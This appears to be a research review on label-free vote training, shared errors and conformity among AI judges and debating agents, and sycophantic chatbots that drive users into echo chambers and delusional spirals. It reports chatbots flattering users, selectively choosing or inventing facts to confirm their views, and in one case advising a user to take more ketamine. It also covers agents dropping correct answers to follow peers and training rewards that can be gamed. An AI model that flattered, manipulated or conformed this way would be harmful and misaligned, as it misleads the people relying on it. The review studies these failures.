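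This suggests that vote training is reasonable when the model already reasons well in the subject, its mistakes differ from question to question, and training is short and uses fresh, varied questions. Although the method trains without labels, the developer still needs some true answers to know when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set.

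### Exploration bonuses

Another remedy is to give the model a bonus for unusual answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large the bonus must be. If $N$ of $G$ attempts give the same answer, each of those $N$ attempts receives a bonus of $c \ln(G/N)$ on top of the vote reward.

Suppose the model has nearly collapsed, so that $G-1$ attempts agree and one differs. Each of the agreeing attempts earns $1 + c\ln\frac{G}{G-1}$ and the odd one out earns $c \ln G$. The odd one out earns more when

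$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}.$$

The threshold falls from 0.514 with 8 attempts to 0.369 with 16, because a lone dissenting answer is rarer among 16 attempts and receives a larger bonus.

The size of the bonus needed also depends on where it enters the calculation. A common training algorithm, GRPO, divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When one of 8 attempts gives a different answer from the rest, the standard deviation of the vote rewards is 0.33, so the division triples the reward gap between agreeing and differing. A bonus added after the division must therefore be about 1.55, three times as large as one added before it, to restore variety in a model that has nearly collapsed. A slightly smaller bonus is enough for a model that still gives varied answers.

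Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, which they chose so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the model's answers were the same. After 200 steps of vote training without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to under 2%, but adding it after the division made almost no difference.

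With the bonus, the model found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it. But a single attempt was right only 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training. Preventing collapse therefore removed nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy that makes vote training attractive.

When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 attempts, the untrained model scored 60.3%, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. Neither kind of training was worthwhile on these problems for someone with a decent way of choosing among answers. The problems were unusually hard for voting, and the model was trained on each one about 25 times, so training might compare better on an ordinary set.

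Another remedy adds a penalty that pulls the model towards giving every answer equal probability. The penalty can be weaker if it is added early, before the model strongly favours one answer. For a question with ten possible answers and the simpler agreement reward, Hwang and Hwang prove that a penalty weight below 0.1 almost always ends in collapse and a weight above 0.28 always prevents it. Between those weights, the result depends on the model's starting probabilities. If one answer starts at 20% and the other nine are equally likely, a weight of about 0.18 is enough to prevent collapse, but if that answer starts at 50%, the weight must exceed 0.28.

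No bonus or penalty of this kind can correct a wrong majority answer. It treats all answers alike, so when training on one question doesn't affect the others, the most common answer to each question stays the most common. Changing that requires something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as a program that checks them.

### Slower labels and closer inspection

A model that votes on its own labels can also change them too quickly. A few samples can shift the majority by chance, training reinforces the shift, and the next vote confirms it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), covers a remedy called Co-Rewarding, which takes the labels from a slowly changing copy of the model so that a shift in the model being trained can't immediately change them.

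However, the teacher shouldn't update too slowly. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, but training on them reproduced much less of the update that true answers would give. A slow teacher also keeps repeating its initial mistakes.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory of past votes to train models that judge which of two responses is better. Each pair's label depends on the current vote plus the average of its earlier labels, and the method skips the pair if the two cancel out. A second, smaller reward goes to judgements whose written explanations resemble one another. The method raised two Qwen3 models' average scores on five benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 and 0.8 for plain majority voting and 1.2 and 1.6 for training on human labels.

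Memory helps when early labels are mostly right. If all of a pair's earlier labels agree, even a unanimous current vote for the other response can't immediately reverse the label. Liang and colleagues trained for only four passes through the data, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of early mistakes over much longer training.

Zhang and colleagues instead look for agreement within a single solution. They split the reasoning into steps and check, after each one, which of the competing final answers the model rates most likely. In correct solutions to questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the solution's own final answer already ranked first after 82% of the steps, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. Their reward favours solutions whose final answer ranks first early and stays there, and adds a bonus for unusual steps.

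This reward stayed accurate for longer during training than a majority vote did, but the final scores were close. On MATH-500, the new method beat TTRL by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three models. The reward also has an obvious weakness, because a model that commits to an answer in its first line and never reconsiders would get the maximum score for consistency even if the answer were wrong.

### Questions about values

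Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another and a developer can eventually look up the right one. Neither condition is guaranteed for moral or political questions, which are also where developers would most like a substitute for human labels.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that draw out a model's knowledge without labels, or with labels only for easy questions. Some of the deliberately difficult datasets had a prominent feature unrelated to truth, some had far more examples of one label than the other, and some had questions with no correct answer. All the methods did worse when the data had a prominent misleading feature, and some did worse when the labels were unbalanced. The methods were also often overconfident on questions about what people ought to do. Combining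 several predictors helped against some misleading features but didn't solve the problem.

Labels can be perfectly coherent and still track the wrong feature. Suppose a developer wants to label the sound arguments in a dataset that is half left-wing and half right-wing. Labels for political side would be very easy to predict from one another, perhaps easier than labels for soundness. A method that maximises predictability could therefore sort the arguments by political side instead, and without any true labels, the developer might never find out.

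An opinion survey provides a cleaner test, because the right label is whatever the people surveyed answered. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used internal coherence maximisation to predict how people in different countries answered survey questions. For the three groups with the lowest accuracy, the researchers then found the four questions on which the method was least confident, supplied the true human answers, and ran it again with those answers fixed. Accuracy improved substantially for all three, and Nigeria's gain was the largest, at 33%. The other groups showed no statistically significant change.

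Coherence fell in the same three groups. Holding some labels fixed can only lower the best available coherence score, so a fall alone means little. But here the less coherent labels were more accurate, so the method had originally produced a set of opinions that was more consistent than the one people held. Choosing the three worst groups probably exaggerates the improvement, since unusually bad results tend to improve on a second run. Even so, four answers from real people corrected an error that increasing coherence could not correct.

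## When AI agents reward or copy one another

A model that takes a majority vote over its own answers can't correct a mistake it makes on most attempts. Developers hope that a group of models will do better, because different models may make different mistakes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes debate as a process in which each agent answers a question alone, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer wins. In a judge panel, several models grade the same output without discussion, and the majority verdict serves as a grade or as a reward in training. Agents on a shared platform can also rate one another over time through upvotes, reputation scores and complaints about broken rules.

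Rewarding agents for agreement can encourage them to abandon correct answers. If training rewards each agent for matching the group's final answer, an agent that has the right answer when four others agree on a wrong one gets no reward unless it switches to theirs.

### What makes agreement informative

Suppose five judges each give the right verdict on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

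$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Nine such judges would reach 90%. Five copies of one judge, which always give the same verdict, stay at 70%.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a unanimous verdict. When five independent judges all agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. Suppose instead that the five repeat one shared verdict on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest. The majority is then right 77% of the time, but a unanimous verdict is right only 74% of the time, because most unanimous verdicts now just repeat the shared one.

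Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance that two judges both accept a false claim into two parts:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both 20%, lowering $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of false claims that both judges accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering $p_1$ and $p_2$ to 15% and leaving $\rho$ at 0.36 cuts that share to 6.8%, so making judges more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated.

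Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They read each model's verdicts on claims from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% when the models came from different families. With a second way of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

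### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

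$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. It would have reached about 94% if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

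Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible. The panel also did better than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time, so a panel is useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

Models also share errors in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, and that models from different companies can also share errors. In one of the paper's datasets, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions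 that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated link.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) derives a limit for any method that picks one of the models' answers. If $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote or selection rule can be right on more than $1-\beta$. Across 67 models, $\beta$ was 5.2% on a mathematics benchmark, based on 17 problems that every model missed. You can't calculate $\beta$ from pairwise correlations, because groups of models with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model is wrong at once.

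Even below the limit, the right answer can be hard to pick out. On a set of difficult questions, the best of 15 models scored 85%, while a perfect selector would have scored 97%. The four selectors that Chen trained or prompted on an easier mix of questions captured almost none of the possible gain. One of them, a language model that read a summary of every model's strengths, always chose the best overall model.

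### When peers change a model's answer

*Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as leaving the expected share of right answers unchanged from one round to the next, although in principle an agent with a good argument could persuade the others and make debate more accurate than a vote. In its tests with Qwen2.5-7B agents, accuracy over five rounds stayed at 80% on medical questions, rose by one percentage point on common-sense questions and fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic.

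Such results may occur partly because agents readily follow a majority. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them six simulated peers' answers, without reasons, and asked again. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
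|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Models lost 63% of their right answers when all their peers were wrong, and corrected 52% of their wrong answers when all their peers were right. Comparing each condition with mixed peers exaggerates the difference, because the right answer already led among the mixed peers. By that comparison, unanimous wrong peers raised the loss of right answers by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised corrections by only 19. In the unanimous conditions, Qwen2.5-7B showed no asymmetry because it nearly always followed the group, whether the group was right or wrong. The other three models were still more likely to give up a right answer than to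 correct a wrong one. Part of this gap probably arises because the questions a model first got wrong tend to be harder.

Models are also more likely to copy peers labelled as members of their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the label matched the model's own group and 7.6% when it named another group. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups had this effect. For peers from the same model family, the increase was not statistically significant. Adding a single correct peer from the other group raised conformity to the model's own group to 21.4%.

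All the majorities in this experiment were wrong, so ignoring outsiders improved the models' answers. If models are just as likely to ignore outsiders who are right, a mixed panel could lose much of the benefit of its variety.

The evidence that larger models yield less is weak. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, the model that yielded most was a small one with 3 billion parameters. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) found the reverse in two Qwen models. Three unanimous peers changed the answers of the 27-billion-parameter model in 39% of cases, compared with 8% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The set-up mattered far more than size, as the smaller model yielded 89% of the time when Ni and Zou hid its own earlier answer from it.

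Ni and Zou also tested whether a model that gives in has lost the fact behind its first answer. They asked questions such as what the capital is of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, which require the model to work out "Spain" without being told. The peers then all answered "Rome". As the model began its second answer, the researchers translated its internal activity into likely words and checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100.

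In three of four models, agents that gave in to their peers still represented the linking fact behind their original answer, such as a country, clearly more often than an unrelated one. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, barely did so until the researchers hid its earlier answer, after which all four did. The agents also represented the fact behind their peers' answer, so this doesn't prove they privately believed their first answer. But a unanimous final round can overstate how far the agents' internal representations agree.

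### Conformity or a justified change of mind

Following a majority is often reasonable. Suppose an agent that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagrees with four peers who are equally reliable. If all five answered independently, the peers have about a 93% chance of being right, and the agent should switch. If the four peers are copies of one model, they count as one opposing vote, and each side is equally likely to be right. An agent that sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart.

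Agents also change some answers without any influence from peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured these changes separately with five GPT-4o agents. On 1,040 questions where the agents disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: with no information about its peers, with their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. Agents changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider without peer information. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw its peers' answers.

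Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced a new one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 answers changed only when the agent also read its peers' reasoning, and these changes included slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146).

Peers can correct an agent only if one of them has the right answer, and no peer had it in about half of the cases where an agent was wrong and didn't change its mind alone. Hao and colleagues therefore compared cases in which a right answer was available, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first choice. After seeing peers' answers, agents corrected about 33% of their errors and abandoned about 24% of their right answers. Qu and colleagues found the opposite, but they used unanimous simulated peers, whereas the agents in Hao and colleagues' study saw real answers that were often divided.

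The corrections did not improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, reading peers' reasoning raised individual accuracy to 45.9%, compared with 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone. But across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and the debate used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without improving group accuracy because an agent's change of answer often doesn't change the majority vote. If three of five agents are right and persuade the other two, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer stays the same.

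### Where groups help

Groups do better when their members are similarly good and fail on different questions. Chen found that, at matched quality, a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote of three different models scored 93.4% on medical questions, compared with 91.2% for five copies of Qwen-32B. Without separate scores for the other two models, it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety. Mixing models does not reliably help by itself. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of small models mostly failed to beat the best group built from a single model.

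Training for debate may help more than assembling a varied group. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small Qwen models to debate. A mixed group of the trained models gained an average of 5.0 points from discussion and improved on all four benchmarks. Debate can also suit tasks with no single right answer. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), mixed-model debate scored 85.6 for quality, compared with 79.2 for voting, though its outputs were less varied. A modified version kept most of the quality gain and produced more varied outputs than voting.

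Since *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) notes that debate among copies of one model often fails to beat plain voting for the same computing budget, developers should compare the two before paying for discussion. Several other safeguards have some support:

- **Reasoning before answering.** This cut conformity to a wrong, unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% in Soffer and colleagues' tests and removed most effects of group labels. Qu and colleagues found a less reliable benefit, and asking models to reflect made them resist good corrections as well as bad ones.
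- **Passing on only messages that differ.** The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) beat a majority vote in eight of twelve comparisons.
- **Looking for contradictions.** If two judges both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error, and nobody needs to know the right answer to detect it. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to set a minimum on shared errors. The check misses judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

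A checked sample of questions is more informative than any of these because it directly shows how often the whole group fails. Qu and colleagues also recommend verifying peers' answers instead of just counting them.

### Reputation on Moltbook

Laboratory debates last a few rounds, but agents on Moltbook can interact for as long as they run. The discussion site, modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 148,335 agents during the site's first month and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. The agents with the most karma, the site's running total of approval, wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. That share fell to about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

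Part of that pattern would appear even if agents ignored votes. If the peak falls at random among an agent's $n$ posts, the average share of posts that come after it is $(n-1)/2n$, which is 25% for two posts and 45% for ten. Agents that post little will therefore have low shares. A share of 60% is higher than expected by chance, but early posts may have drawn more votes for other reasons.

Feng and colleagues also report that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their stated personas after their peak. They did not compare this with the change around a randomly chosen post, and agents drifted from their personas during their first week anyway. Templated posts for creating a digital token made up 57% of the dataset, and most were published on a single day, which could have pulled many agents away from their personas at once.

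Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, made a stricter comparison. They checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved closer to the best-rated of its previous ten and further from the worst-rated, then repeated the calculation with the votes randomly shuffled. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on no change. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more similar to that post either. The test covers only what agents write, so votes might still make some of them post more often.

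There was also little interaction for agents to learn from. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original poster never joined in, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Karma was a poor measure of contribution, since the account with the most had written only four posts. Feng and colleagues did find agents complaining about the token spam, which looks like enforcement of a norm. But agents hardly ever downvoted, so a reward based on votes would barely have reflected those complaints.

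Much of the agents' behaviour on Moltbook came from the site's instructions. Agents regularly fetched a file from the site and followed it as a checklist. After the site capped new agents' activity in February, they took an average of 88% fewer actions on their first day. In early March, a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

People also control the accounts, so a Moltbook account's history isn't a reliable record of one autonomous agent's behaviour. A human owner verifies each agent, and *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see the instructions an owner gives it. An owner who notices a popular post might tell the agent to write more, which would look like an agent responding to upvotes. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that activity peaked during North American and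 European business hours and that many accounts may share one network origin. Agents also published passwords and access keys, some of which could have let outsiders post in the agents' names.

Even if an agent did respond to votes, its underlying model might not have changed, because an agent can adapt to text in its context or saved notes and lose the adaptation when someone clears them. Training changes the model itself. Brach and colleagues tested the effect of training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on Moltbook posts, and its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7% with the heaviest training. The same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the damage was not specific to writing by AI agents. The fine-tuning taught the model to imitate posts whether or not other agents had upvoted them, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer used the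 votes as a reward.

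## How echo chambers form in conversations and across populations

An echo chamber is a setting in which people or models keep receiving their own views back as if they were new evidence. For example, when a chatbot agrees with its user, the user may count the agreement as a second opinion, but a reply that only reflects what the user just typed adds no evidence. An echo chamber can involve one person and one chatbot, or millions of people and a model that developers keep retraining on what those people write.

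Another person's agreement can be evidence that a belief is true. Suppose a patient suspects that a rash is an allergy, and a doctor who hasn't heard this theory examines the rash and reaches the same diagnosis. The patient should become more confident, because the doctor would have made a different diagnosis if the signs had pointed to something else. If a chatbot would have endorsed any theory the patient typed, its agreement should not make the patient more confident.

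Selective exposure to media also differs from an echo chamber. Someone who reads only one newspaper gets a slanted view, but the newspaper prints the same articles whatever that reader thinks. Search engines are closer to an echo chamber, because people who suspect that caffeine is harmful tend to search for its risks and find pages about them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) points out that a search engine still chooses among existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text in response to the user's opinion. That text then shapes the user's opinion.

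### A model of one conversation

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery alone could produce such confidence in a user who reasons perfectly.

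The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. In truth, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
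3. With probability $\pi$, the chatbot tries to please. It gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old belief in each answer by the probability of seeing that reply if the answer were true.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each reply that points to danger multiplies the user's odds on danger by $\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$, and each reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds needs 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety to reach that confidence, because 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and $1.5^{11}$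 is about 86 while $1.5^{12}$ is about 130.

The loop appears in the chance that the next reply points to danger. If $b$ is the user's current belief in danger, that chance is

$$q = \pi b + 0.4(1-\pi).$$

With $\pi = 0.5$, an undecided user has a 45% chance of getting a misleading reply and so tends to drift towards the truth. The chance rises to 50% at $b = 0.6$ and 60% at $b = 0.8$. A single misleading reply moves an undecided user to $b = 0.6$, and above that level further conversation tends to make the error worse. If $\pi$ is below one sixth, there is no such level, and only a chance run of misleading replies can produce a spiral.

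Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each of 11 values of $\pi$. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of conversations with one that always tried to please. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer.

The researchers then limited the chatbot to true statements, so that it could please the user only by choosing which fact to mention. The table gives the exact chance, under the paper's settings, that a naive user ever becomes 99% sure of the falsehood in a conversation with no time limit. The simulations stopped at 100 rounds, so the chance in a simulation can be no higher than these figures.

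| Chance that the chatbot tries to please ($\pi$) | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

A chatbot can mislead with true statements because it can choose between two facts. A fact picked at random has a 40% chance of supporting a user's worry about vaccines, but the chance that at least one of the two supports it is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$.

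### Why good reasoning doesn't prevent a spiral

To weigh evidence with Bayes' rule, people must first make an assumption about where it comes from. The naive user does the arithmetic correctly but treats replies chosen to please as random samples of the facts.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled an informed user, who knows how the chatbot might try to please but not how often it does so ($\pi$). This user estimates $\pi$ while judging the vaccine question, and becomes sceptical if the replies match their own opinions too often. Spirals were much rarer with this user, but their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards they became less common because the flattery was easy to detect.

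Informed users fared worse when the chatbot was limited to true statements than when it could invent facts. A chatbot that invents facts always supports the user's opinion, while one limited to true facts sometimes can't find any that do. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this makes the truthful chatbot's bias harder to detect. They compare the finding to a known result in economics, that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

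The informed user's risk is small, however. Under Bayesian updating, someone who starts with even odds and correctly models the source of the evidence has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. This limit applies to the informed user's average risk over all values of $\pi$ they consider possible. The high rates in the table therefore depend on the user being wrong about the chatbot, and teaching people how chatbots behave would remove most of the risk in this model. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small increase matters when a product has a billion users.

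Real users may not respond to a warning the way the informed user does. Transcripts show that Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral.

The rates also depend on several other assumptions, including the value of $\pi$. Chandra and colleagues estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. In that study, a user disputed models' answers to medical and mathematical questions, and the models swapped a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. The study doesn't show how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone in a long conversation.

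Also, the simulated user learns only from the chatbot. If half of the user's evidence came from impartial sources, a $\pi$ of 0.5 would have much the same effect as a $\pi$ of 0.25. The model therefore fits isolated people best. But it leaves out lost sleep, strong emotions and withdrawal from friends, which could make real spirals worse.

Logs of real delusional spirals show chatbots doing something close to the pleasing strategy. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 study, found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said, extended it and then called it unique. Because these conversations had already gone wrong, the logs can't show how often such messages appear in ordinary chats.

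### An experiment on choosing evidence

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar conclusion by a simpler route. Suppose a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user has just stated, and the user takes them for examples drawn from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state and the examples they might see,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0),$$

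where $h$ is any hypothesis, $d_0$ is what the user knew beforehand and $d_1$ is the chatbot's example. As a group, users get no closer to the truth, yet each grows more confident in their own hypothesis. This matches the 50% in the table, where users who begin undecided split evenly between truth and falsehood.

The researchers tested this on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "add two each time" learns little from 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, but 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong.

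| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

The unmodified chatbot hadn't been told to flatter, but it did as badly as one told to confirm every guess and raised people's confidence by a similar amount. It may tend to produce examples that fit what the user has said, which would make the choice of examples more harmful than praise. Some of the differences are uncertain, though. The gap between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't statistically significant, and more people dropped out of the random group, perhaps because they were struggling.

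### How often models side with the user

Number puzzles have little personal importance, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied advice about people's own behaviour. It first measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

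The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, which makes the gap larger than the wording suggests. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows each model's difference from that baseline. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives these differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average difference was 48, which would put the models at about 87% if it is in percentage points, more than twice the human rate, but at only 58% if it is a relative increase.

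The other two sets of questions support this reading. One contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the community had decided they were. The human endorsement rate was therefore zero, so no relative increase can be calculated. The models' average rate was 51%. On the other set, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a signature, their average was 47%. The mean of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49.

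The rates for advice questions and harmful actions are based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the typical model. On the Reddit posts, endorsement rates ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, they talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after a flattering reply than after a critical one, on a seven-point scale.

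| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone | Imagined conflict, varying the label (AI or human) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

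A neutral, machine-like tone did not protect participants from being influenced. They trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. People who saw the adviser as objective were more strongly affected, and many described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest.

Participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot 6–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Developers can train on ratings like these, which would extend the loop beyond one conversation.

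The experiments lack a neutral comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), explains that the critical chatbot in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show how far apart flattery and criticism move people, but not which of the two has the larger effect. The researchers report that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

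### Three weeks of use

In a longer trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. They scored no lower on intellectual humility and did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not increase blame of the other person or make participants less willing to see that person's side.

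These results suggest that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from criticism lowering people's certainty. Flattery would still do harm in that case, because a person who was in the wrong misses the criticism that might have led to an apology. Other evidence points to a direct effect of flattery. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

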